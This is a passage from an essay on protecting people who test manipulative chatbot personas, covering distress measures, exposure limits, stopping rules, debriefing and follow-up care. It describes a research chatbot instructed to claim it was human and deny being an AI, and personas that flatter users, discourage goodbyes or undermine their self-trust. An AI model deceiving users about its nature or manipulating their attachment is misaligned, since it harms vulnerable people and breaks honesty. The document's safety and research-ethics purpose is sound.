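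The case for including vulnerable people is much weaker in a test of a manipulative persona than in a drug trial, because the drug might help them. Researchers should keep the exclusions and study vulnerable users through simulations, donated chat logs and observation of people who already use chatbots. They should also publish the exclusion criteria next to the results. If those other methods find a danger, the safeguards have to apply to all users, because a developer can't tell which of them would have failed the screening.

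### What the measures can miss

The quickest measure is SUDS, the 0-to-100 self-rating of distress, which takes a few seconds and works well for panic, fear or shame. Trauma questionnaires cover symptoms such as unwanted memories and avoidance of reminders. Both rely on the harm feeling bad, so they can miss a tester who is happy because she has come to believe she has a cosmic mission.

Questionnaires about the self come closer to measuring identity destabilization, but the choice of questionnaire matters. In Kim's study, individual self-esteem did not change significantly even though volunteers' view of their group's standing worsened. A self-esteem questionnaire can also miss instability, because a person can think highly of herself without having a settled idea of who she is.

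The Self-Concept Clarity Scale, published in 1996, measures stability more directly. People rate how much they agree that, for example, their beliefs about themselves often conflict. A sharp fall in a tester's score would be a good reason to pause a test, but a rise would not be reassuring. Ines, the imaginary accountant who came to see her caution as a mask, would probably score higher on the ninth day than at the start.

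A tester could write a more concrete baseline before the first session, recording what she values, whom she trusts, what she plans to do next year and which beliefs she least expects to change. Later she would try to recall her answers. If she insists that she always had doubts about her marriage but her baseline contradicts this, she may have lost track of which beliefs were hers. People misremember their old opinions anyway, so researchers would need to compare her with testers of an ordinary chatbot. They would also need to show that the method works before relying on it.

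Clinicians treat insight as separate from delusions and rate it themselves after an interview. *Role of Clinical Insight at First Month in Predicting Relapse* reports on 88 people with a first episode of psychosis. The 22 who relapsed by the end of the year had shown poorer insight one month into the study. These people were already ill, so the result may not apply to a healthy tester whose insight declines slightly. But it supports having a clinician talk to testers instead of asking them to tick a box about their own judgement.

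People close to a tester can notice changes at home that she doesn't mention. *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia* describes a survey by Herz and Melville of 145 patients and 80 family members. Among the relatives, 68% said noticeable symptoms began at least a week before a relapse, compared with about half of the patients. But 11% of the relatives put the interval at less than a day, and the paper describes early warning signs as fairly unreliable in general. A weekly call to a tester's sister would often reveal symptoms before a relapse, but not always. Relatives can also object to harmless changes, such as a wife's new confidence, so their concern should lead to a clinical interview before anyone treats it as proof of harm.

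Reviewing transcripts is essential for finding out what the model did, but it's a weak test of how the tester is doing. Mehta and colleagues warn that researchers can easily mistake religious, figurative, fictional or joking statements for delusions. In the companion-app study by Deng and colleagues, software flagged about 24% of exchanges with the psychologically healthiest participants, mostly for violence or harassment, and only 6% to 12% of those with more vulnerable groups. The paper's examples include gory battles with game characters. A monitor who concentrated on the people with the most flags would have spent most of the time on the healthiest participants.

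The opposite error is more serious. Morrin points out that people can deteriorate over days or weeks while nothing in the text looks overtly unsafe. They may use the chatbot compulsively, think about little else, lose sleep and withdraw from other people. Usage records can reveal some of this. If a tester talks to the persona at three in the morning several nights in a row, someone should phone her, even if the conversations are pleasant.

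### Limits on exposure

An exposure limit protects testers even when every measure fails. Researchers should run simulated users through the same schedule of conversations before exposing any person to it. The FDA's draft guidance *Psychedelic Drugs* (2023) similarly rules out human tests of a psychedelic that lacks an adequate history of human use until other studies have established its safety.

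Kim's and Deng's teams kept exposure short, but Graupensperger's team rewarded longer use. They paid $50 a week to anyone who used the chatbot for at least an hour, and $30 to anyone who used it for more than half an hour. That may be acceptable for a supportive chatbot that researchers want people to try properly. It would be a bad scheme for a persona that may cause dependence, because the most attached testers would have no limit on their use and uneasy testers would lose money by cutting down.

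Capping the length of each conversation is useful but not enough. Morrin describes how Microsoft temporarily limited the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose turned strange. The company had acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to depart from the intended tone. Such a cap stops a model from drifting within one conversation, but a model with memory can return to the same theme in a later one.

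Researchers therefore also need gaps between sessions. In the studies covered by *Safety pharmacology of acute LSD administration in healthy subjects*, sessions were at least ten days apart, which leaves time to notice a bad reaction before repeating the dose. A companion test that depends on daily use can't have gaps that long, but it could include two days off after the first three sessions. Researchers could also use those days to see how badly a tester misses the persona.

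Software should enforce session limits, because testers will ignore a polite instruction to stop when a persona asks them to stay a little longer. It can also block access at night. It can't prevent testers from continuing with their own chatbots, so staff should ask about that at every check.

### Checks during and between sessions

Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched Kim's volunteers by video and were ready to end the session if necessary. Volunteers could pause or stop at any time and still receive full pay. The monitors did not end any task early, although five volunteers reacted in worrying ways.

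That may have been the right decision, or the signs may have emerged only in the interview afterwards. The paper gives no threshold at which the monitors would have stepped in. Volunteers rated their distress only before and after the task, so no one could use the scores to track distress during it. Another rating halfway through would have taken almost no effort.

Supervision is much heavier in psychedelic trials. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Clinical Trial Design for Psychedelic Drug Development* (2026), two monitors should observe each treatment session. The lead monitor needs graduate-level training and an independent licence in psychotherapy, and the assistant needs at least a year's experience in mental health care. If the lead monitor isn't a physician, a physician must be able to arrive within 15 minutes.

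Good monitors also know what the person is normally like. *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety* describes a trial with cancer patients in which the two monitors spent an average of 7.9 hours with each participant before the first dose and met them again the next day. In the LSD studies, investigators asked participants before each session whether anything unusual had happened, how they had slept, and whether they felt stressed or ready. The same questions would suit a chatbot test, and a tester could answer them in two minutes.

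The staffing is harder to copy. The FDA's draft calls for two monitors because a psychedelic can leave people vulnerable for up to 12 hours. Staff can stay with someone for that long, but not for a month, as a tester would need. A company could supervise her first few sessions in person. After that, most of the protection has to come from checks between sessions.

A check at the end of a conversation may mislead staff. In Deng's study, mood tended to rise during conversations, but in a group of 12 people with high social anxiety, average mood fell from the first day to the sixth (*p* = 0.024). This was one of many comparisons in a small group, so the decline may be due to chance. Still, a tester's mood could decline over several weeks even if it improved during every session. On the morning after a session, when the immediate lift has faded, staff should ask about sleep, time with other people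 and the urge to return.

Testers won't complete every check. In *Feasibility of using a smartphone app to assess early signs*, 18 people who had recently had a psychotic relapse were asked to report symptoms weekly for six months, and to do a telephone interview if their psychotic symptoms rose markedly. They completed 65% of the app assessments and 58% of the interviews. A tester may miss a check because she is busy or because she has been up all night talking to the persona. Staff can't know which, so they should suspend her access until they have spoken to her.

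### Recording harm that feels good

Trials of therapy chatbots offer few examples of how to record harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Only two reported formally monitoring adverse events (unwanted medical events during a trial), and none defined what would count as one. Most reported no human monitoring of the conversations.

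The lack of a definition affects how safety results are reported. In the trial of the chatbot Therabot, clinicians supervised every reply. The abstract of *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot. Yet *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a later pilot of a different chatbot, cites the same trial as having had no adverse events and does not mention these interventions.

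Pleasant effects are the easiest to leave out of safety records. In 2024 the FDA declined to approve MDMA for use with therapy for PTSD. HCPLive (2025) reports that one of the agency's three main concerns was missing information about effects that participants or staff had considered favourable. The trial's protocol covered any medical occurrence, but the instructions in its training manual were to leave out positive effects. The FDA confirmed in its slides that the researchers did not collect events related to the drug's potential for abuse if they seemed positive, favourable or neutral. In its draft guidance, the agency asks investigators to record euphoria even when they think it is part of the treatment.

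Chatbot researchers should record even the changes that testers welcome, because some of the worst outcomes may begin as elation. They could define an adverse event as any new or worsening change in mood, sleep, beliefs, relationships or chatbot use, whether or not the tester welcomes it or anyone blames the persona. Staff would then record, for example, that a tester feels chosen, needs only four hours of sleep and has never been happier.

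### Illustration: 1,000 checks

Suppose 25 testers each answer a short questionnaire twice a day for 20 days, which makes 1,000 checks, and a real problem is present at ten of them. The questionnaire has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it raises an alarm at 80% of the checks with a problem. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it raises no alarm at 90% of the checks without one.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
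|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No problem | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The questionnaire catches eight problems, but only about one alarm in 13 is real. If a single alarm ended a tester's participation, a tester with nothing wrong would have a 1.5% chance of getting through all 40 checks (0.9⁴⁰, if false alarms are independent). The researchers would lose nearly everyone and be tempted to raise the threshold, which would make them miss more real problems.

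A better solution is to respond to each alarm first with a pause and a ten-minute call, which would take staff about 18 hours in all. Only people who still seem unwell would go on to a clinician. If the call and the clinical interview together identify 90% of the real problems and rule out 95% of the false alarms, the test would be ended about seven times for real problems and five times by mistake. Ending the test needlessly after five of 1,000 checks is tolerable, since a healthy tester loses only her access to the persona.

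Testers have to keep their pay during a pause. If a tester loses a day's pay whenever she reports sleeping badly, she will soon stop reporting it. The study's design should also allow for missing days, so that staff don't hesitate to pause someone for fear of spoiling the data.

Graupensperger's team used a system of this kind. They deliberately made their software sensitive, and it flagged ten of the 125 participants. Clinicians read each flagged transcript within two hours and decided that nobody needed a phone call. The five alarms about self-harm came from remarks such as a fear of dying during a panic attack. Reading ten transcripts is little work if it could identify someone at risk of suicide. None of the ten turned out to be a real case, but the software may have missed one among the other participants.

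### Who can end the test

Every test needs a named person who can end it without asking permission. That person should not be the lead researcher or anyone who needs the product to ship. Zimbardo was both lead researcher and prison superintendent in his Stanford experiment, and holding both roles kept him from stopping it sooner. A deputy has to be available at night and at weekends. Both people need access to the transcripts and a way to switch off the persona themselves.

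They also need rules written in advance, or they will have to decide under pressure whether a bad evening is bad enough. The rules for a companion test might look like this:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Distress reaches 70 on SUDS or rises by 30 points | Pause the session and talk to the tester |
| A missed check, a nearly sleepless night or a worried relative | Suspend access and call the same day |
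| Suicidal thoughts, loss of insight or a condition in the tester's own instruction | End her participation and arrange care |
| Serious or lasting harm to any tester | Suspend the whole study until outsiders have reviewed it |

The thresholds of 70 and 30 are somewhat arbitrary, since nobody has worked out the best values for chatbot tests. Fixing them beforehand still helps, because staff can't move them when a promising session starts to go wrong. A monitor should be free to stop a session earlier on a hunch.

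Software can carry out an urgent stop faster than a person. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) studied AI systems that interview people about their mental health. The systems had instructions to stop if they identified acute danger, display a fixed message about human or emergency help, and record the event for review. Two of the conversations the researchers analysed ended this way. The program that monitors a conversation and stops it should be separate from any persona designed to keep people talking.

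Researchers can also automate rules for a whole study. *SAGE* (2026) describes trials of new instructions for Ash, the mental-health chatbot. Software scores each version for safety violations and sycophancy, and a version that scores worse than the earlier one can't advance. In live tests, the system automatically returns to the earlier version if safety deteriorates. This is a sensible safeguard for users, but the scores measure the chatbot's behaviour, so a version could pass even if its users were losing sleep.

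Larger drug trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts who examine the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. Unlike an ethics board, it follows the participants during the study. Kim's 20 single sessions hardly needed such a board, but a month-long test with exposed testers needs one, even if its only members are a psychiatrist, a statistician and someone who has been through a delusional spiral.

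Such a board could suspend the study if, for example, clinicians have to withdraw two or more of the first ten testers. The chance of suspension is 9% if the persona causes harm that requires withdrawal in 5% of people, and 85% if it does so in 30%. The rule protects people only if researchers stagger the start. If all the testers begin on the same day, most of them will have had weeks of exposure by the time the board meets.

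## Leaving a test, debriefing and follow-up

A session may end because the tester wants to stop, a monitor has stepped in or the time is up. The persona's influence can outlast the session, so researchers have to plan for the minutes and months that follow.

### Why people stay

Consent forms routinely promise that people can withdraw at any time, but a tester may have reasons to stay. She may lose the evening's fee if she leaves, or she may feel loyal to the team or the cause. One volunteer in the study by Kim and colleagues found the task hurtful but felt that "these wounds have to accumulate for AI to become more ethically robust". Someone who thinks of her distress as a contribution may feel that leaving would waste it.

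A third reason testers may stay is the chatbot itself. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes a month-long study in which 22 adults talked to Day, a companion chatbot that the researchers had built. When one participant tried to drop a topic, Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now". Another participant felt she had hurt its feelings and thought, "I need to make up for it". People could close the chat whenever they liked, and one left a session after ten messages because it annoyed her. But participants averaged 3.4 hours of conversation in total, when the study required only 40 minutes. They probably stayed longer in large part because they enjoyed it.

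A tester should be able to leave with a single action outside the conversation, such as pressing a button or texting a member of staff. She should not have to give a reason, and the software should close the chat before the persona can reply. If she leaves a single session early, she should receive the whole fee, as Kim's volunteers did. In a two-week test, paying her for every day up to and including the day she leaves avoids a completion bonus, but she still loses the income she expected from the remaining days. The company could offer her ordinary work for those days.

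A tester who leaves a test needs to talk that same day to someone who won't try to persuade her to come back. Pendse and colleagues report that content moderators have avoided counsellors because they feared traumatizing the counsellors or suspected them of reporting to their employer. Some newsrooms employ ombudspeople who know how journalists show distress and can direct them to help. Pendse and colleagues suggest that AI companies hire current or former red-teamers for a similar job. A former tester would be harder to shock than most counsellors, but would also need to be independent of managers.

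### Closing access to the persona

If a tester has become suicidal or delusional, staff should end her access to the persona immediately, even if she no longer wants to leave. Losing access suddenly can also hurt a tester who is well but attached to the persona. Yun and colleagues cite research in which users of the companion chatbot Replika reported "genuine grief" and serious mental health crises after abrupt changes such as the removal of affectionate behaviour.

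Tapering might be gentler than a clean break. For example, a tester could have three short conversations over a week with a version of the persona that no longer flatters her or discourages goodbyes. But this prolongs her contact with something that may be harming her, and whether it hurts less is an open question. Tapering is therefore best reserved for people whom a clinician has judged to be well.

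The persona can also prepare testers for the end of the test. When one of Yun's participants said goodbye, Day replied, "I'm just here whenever you want to chat again". If a test has a fixed end date, researchers should instruct the persona to mention that date and never to promise that it will always be available.

Yun's participants could keep a copy of their data. Saved conversations are useful to a clinician, but a tester could paste them into an ordinary chatbot and continue the conversation there. Staff could instead hold the copy for the first few weeks and send it to any clinician the tester names.

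### Stepping out of a part

De-roling is a set routine testers can use to leave behind a character they have played. Pendse and colleagues borrow it from the theatre, where actors use it to reinforce who they are apart from the character. Actors also hold debriefings, where they talk with others about what playing the part was like.

Suppose a tester has spent an hour playing a man who wants a chatbot's help in controlling his girlfriend. A routine based on the practices that Pendse and colleagues describe might have five steps:

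1. Before the session, she talks to someone who has done similar work about what it is like. She then signs in to a computer profile that she uses only for testing.
2. Afterwards, she closes that profile and goes to another room. If she works from home, she at least switches to a different chat application.
3. She describes the character as a separate person and says what she lent him. The jealousy was his, for example, but the talent for wheedling was hers.
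4. She tells colleagues how it felt to play him and to succeed, as well as which prompts worked.
5. Over the next few days, she watches for her own usual signs of stress.

For the third step, some actors imagine the character as a friend. Few people would want to befriend a white supremacist, so Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers think of such a character as a coworker.

The last step is borrowed from journalists who handle traumatic material. They write down beforehand how stress tends to affect their behaviour, emotions, bodies and beliefs about the work. One photographer may drink more and miss deadlines, while another may feel sick or start to doubt the point of journalism. When the signs appear, they cut down their exposure to the material.

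These practices have little experimental support. Pendse and colleagues draw on experience in theatre and journalism, and cite no trial comparing performers or red-teamers who de-role with those who don't. They also mention a journalists' ritual of imagining protective clothing or bulletproof glass before looking at a screen, but McDonough and colleagues detected no benefit from imagining the glass. Talking to colleagues has somewhat better support from the surveys of moderators, though these can't show that it prevents distress.

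De-roling takes a few minutes and is unlikely to do harm, so it is worth using, but it doesn't justify longer sessions. It is also of little use to an exposed tester, who hasn't been playing a character.

### Beliefs that survive an explanation

In research, debriefing means explaining what the researchers did, correcting any false beliefs it caused and checking on the participant. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) traces the word to the Royal Air Force, which used it for questioning pilots after missions in the Second World War. Its first published use in psychology was in Milgram's defence of his obedience experiments. Psychologists came to rely on debriefing to undo the effects of their experiments, mostly without testing whether it worked.

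*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) found that debriefing can leave false beliefs in place. In the study, 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told each student that she had done well or badly, then explained that they had chosen her result at random beforehand. Many students still rated their own ability in line with the false result. Observers who had watched the procedure and heard the explanation also rated the students in line with it. A second kind of debriefing, which also described how beliefs can outlive their evidence, generally removed the students' false beliefs about themselves.

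A popular theory is that people look for causes of a surprising result and still find those causes convincing after they learn the result was false. A student falsely told that she had failed may have remembered several times when she misread a friend's mood. Those memories are real, and learning that her score was invented doesn't erase them. Psychologists still dispute this theory, and Miketta cites one experiment in which imagining an outcome had as much effect as explaining it. If the theory is right, though, a tester who hears from a persona every evening that her caution is a mask has two weeks to collect memories that seem to fit.

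Later research shows more precisely what makes a correction last. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed 439 students a video of a theft. About half then answered questions containing two false details, that the thief had stolen a camera (it was a wallet) and that a woman's grey jacket was red. Some students had no debriefing, and some had a typical one, which explained that the study had included misinformation. Others had a fuller version that described how such memory errors arise and reassured them that these were normal. It also corrected the false detail about the camera but did not mention the jacket.

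The table covers the students who had accepted a false detail, and gives the share who still did about eight days later.

| Debriefing | Camera | Red jacket |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Typical | 65% | 78% |
| Fuller, naming only the camera | 18% | 74% |

The fuller debriefing gave students the same explanation of memory errors for both details, but that explanation barely changed their belief in the red jacket, so naming the mistake seems to have been essential. The exact percentages are uncertain because roughly 70 students in each group saw the false details and only some accepted them, but the contrast between 18% and 74% is too large to dismiss.

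Debriefing can also work on more personal beliefs. *Unringing the bell* (2024) reports that debriefing succeeded after a study that tried to give 123 people a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping mall. But only 14% said they remembered the invented event, so the researchers had few memories to retract. Traces of a false memory may also remain after a person stops believing it. Greenspan and Loftus quote a participant in another study who accepted that a childhood balloon ride had never happened but added, "I really still have images of the balloon".

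After a test of a manipulative persona, telling the tester that "the chatbot sometimes said untrue things" is an inadequate debriefing. Someone has to read the conversations beforehand and address particular claims. A debriefer might say, "It told you on four evenings that your sister envies you. We had instructed it to criticize your family, and all it knew about her was what you had typed." Showing the tester the written instruction would help, because people who have just learned that researchers misled them may suspect another trick.

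The memory studies also had a right answer, which a debriefer may lack. The thief in those studies stole a wallet, but nobody can tell Ines, the imaginary accountant, whether her caution really is a mask. The debriefer can only explain why the chatbot's opinion is not evidence, and should admit that the question remains open. It may help to ask her for a couple of occasions when caution served her well. In research that Miketta describes, thinking of a few reasons for the opposite view could weaken a discredited belief. Asking for many reasons did not help, probably because people struggled to find them.

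### Revealing a chatbot's instructions in stages

Yun and colleagues gradually disclosed to participants what they had concealed. Participants knew that Day was a chatbot, but not that it had hidden strategies, which were to keep probing a subject or to get "bored" and change it. The researchers had also instructed Day to present itself as human, and when one participant pointed out that it was an AI, Day denied it.

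A 40-minute interview at the end had three stages. Participants first went through their own conversations and marked moments that struck them. They then read anonymized extracts from other people's conversations. Finally, the researchers showed them Day's profile of them, its notes on how to talk to them, its stored memories and its goals for future conversations. One profile described "deep-seated guilt", and a goal for that participant was to explore where the guilt came from. A full debriefing followed.

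The disclosure changed how all 22 participants saw the conversations, but in different ways. One concluded that "Day was the mastermind of our conversation". Another compared it to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. A third approved of the design but would have preferred not to know about it. Even afterwards, participants described Day as wanting or deciding things.

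The stages were meant to record what people thought before the researchers corrected them. This would be just as useful in a test for psychological harm, since a debriefer can't address a false belief without knowing that the tester holds it. The extracts from other conversations could be even more valuable. If the persona told Ines that her caution was a mask and told a reckless tester that his daring was a mask, reading both would give her a good reason to doubt its insight. Testers would have to agree to this beforehand. Yun's participants had consented to others possibly reading their messages, but did not know about this part of the interview.

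Staging also has drawbacks. Participants had to wait until the end of the study to learn about the strategies, and reading a machine's account of their guilt can be upsetting. The study ended with the debriefing, so it can't show how people felt a week later.

### Distress that outlasts the correction

People can accept a correction and still have the feelings that the false information caused. In an experiment that Miketta describes, participants learned pleasant or unpleasant meanings for Chinese symbols, then found out that the meanings were false. They remembered the true, neutral meanings but still preferred the symbols they had first learned with pleasant meanings. Similarly, a tester may accept that a persona's affection was scripted and still miss it. A debriefer should therefore ask the tester separately what she believes and how she feels.

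Miketta's eight studies tested whether debriefing relieves distress. In five of them, people received feedback that threatened their self-esteem. Debriefing failed to undo the effects, which lasted a day or longer. In two others, people played a virtual ball game in which the other players seemed to exclude them. A kind of debriefing that is supposed to be especially effective did not significantly improve their mood, and some effects lasted several hours.

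The eighth study used distressing films and involved no deception, so there was nothing to correct. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress had fallen sharply after 20 days but had not completely gone. The effects of such films can therefore last longer than the few days researchers tend to expect.

Greenspan and Loftus are more optimistic. They say more extensive debriefings tend to work better, citing a later article that Miketta co-wrote, among other evidence. Both views may be right, because a better debriefing could reduce distress without removing it.

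Kim and colleagues tried several kinds of relief after their volunteers finished provoking the chatbot. The first was a break with a five-minute guided breathing video. In describing the procedure, they say volunteers could decline the meditation and simply rest, but in the ethics section they call it "mandatory". The first account is more detailed and probably correct. Letting volunteers decline is also the better policy, since some people find breathing exercises unpleasant.

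The researchers then interviewed the volunteers for 30 to 60 minutes before debriefing them. In the debriefing, they explained the purpose of the study, told volunteers that discomfort was a natural reaction and attributed the hurt to discrimination, not personal inadequacy. Aftercare consisted of the week of free counselling contacts and, for the five volunteers who had reacted in worrying ways, advice to seek follow-up support.

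This was considerate, but the study can't show whether it helped. Volunteers completed their last questionnaires before the break, so there are no scores from after the meditation or the debriefing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the safeguards separately. One more SUDS rating at the end would have shown whether distress had fallen, but not which safeguard had reduced it.

### Checking on testers later

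A week of counselling is also short. Kim and colleagues warn that triggers can emerge late, and they recommend long-term care. In 1973 the American Psychological Association made researchers responsible for detecting and correcting undesirable effects, including long-term ones where relevant. The 2002 wording that Greenspan and Loftus quote is weaker, because it requires researchers to minimize harm once they become "aware" of it, and a team that never asks testers about harm is unlikely to become aware of it.

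Staff should therefore contact every tester, including those who left early, instead of waiting for them to call. The first call should come the next morning and cover sleep, mood and any urge to return to the persona or recreate it elsewhere. After a week, staff can check whether corrected beliefs have come back. After a month, most ordinary distress should have faded, so anyone who still has symptoms should see a clinician.

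At six months, an exposed tester should answer her baseline questions about values and beliefs again, to see whether any change has lasted. Following people for that long is feasible. *Fool me twice* followed up 630 people six months after they had read invented political news in an experiment.

Some testers will not reply. In the study of the theft video, 81 of the 529 students who completed the first session did not complete the second, which was only about a week later. Staff should phone a tester who doesn't reply and, if they can't reach her, contact the person she named before the test.

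### Who pays for treatment

The company that runs the test should pay for treatment, since it chose the risk and benefits from the results. If treatment depended on testers' own insurance, contractors could be left without any. Pendse and colleagues cite the case of a content moderator who had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist. They propose an organization for red-teamers across companies, which could arrange health insurance as the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA does. SAG-AFTRA members qualify by earning roughly $27,540 or working more than 106 days. A freelancer hired for a two-week test would fall far short of either threshold, so the company needs to buy insurance or set money aside before the first session.

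Proving that a test caused a psychological problem would be hard, especially if symptoms appear months later. The company could pay for an assessment and the first few months of treatment for any new psychological problem that appears within a year of the test, without asking for proof of the cause. After that, payments would continue if an independent clinician decided it was likely enough that the test had contributed. The company would sometimes pay for an illness that would have happened anyway, but this is fairer than making a tester who no longer trusts her own judgement prove the cause. Payment should not depend on her finishing the test or keeping quiet about the harm.

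### What the board and later testers should learn

Researchers should report serious harm to the ethics board immediately, even if it appears after the study has closed. After each round of calls, they should also report how many testers started, how many left and who decided that they should leave, and how many had lasting problems. They should include how many testers they could not reach, because leaving out that number would make a test look safer than it was.

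Later testers need the same information before they consent. Their form might read, "Of 20 earlier testers, three stopped early, one needed treatment for four months, and we could not reach two after six months." In a group that small, colleagues may guess who needed treatment, so the form should leave out that tester's job, diagnosis and what the persona told her.
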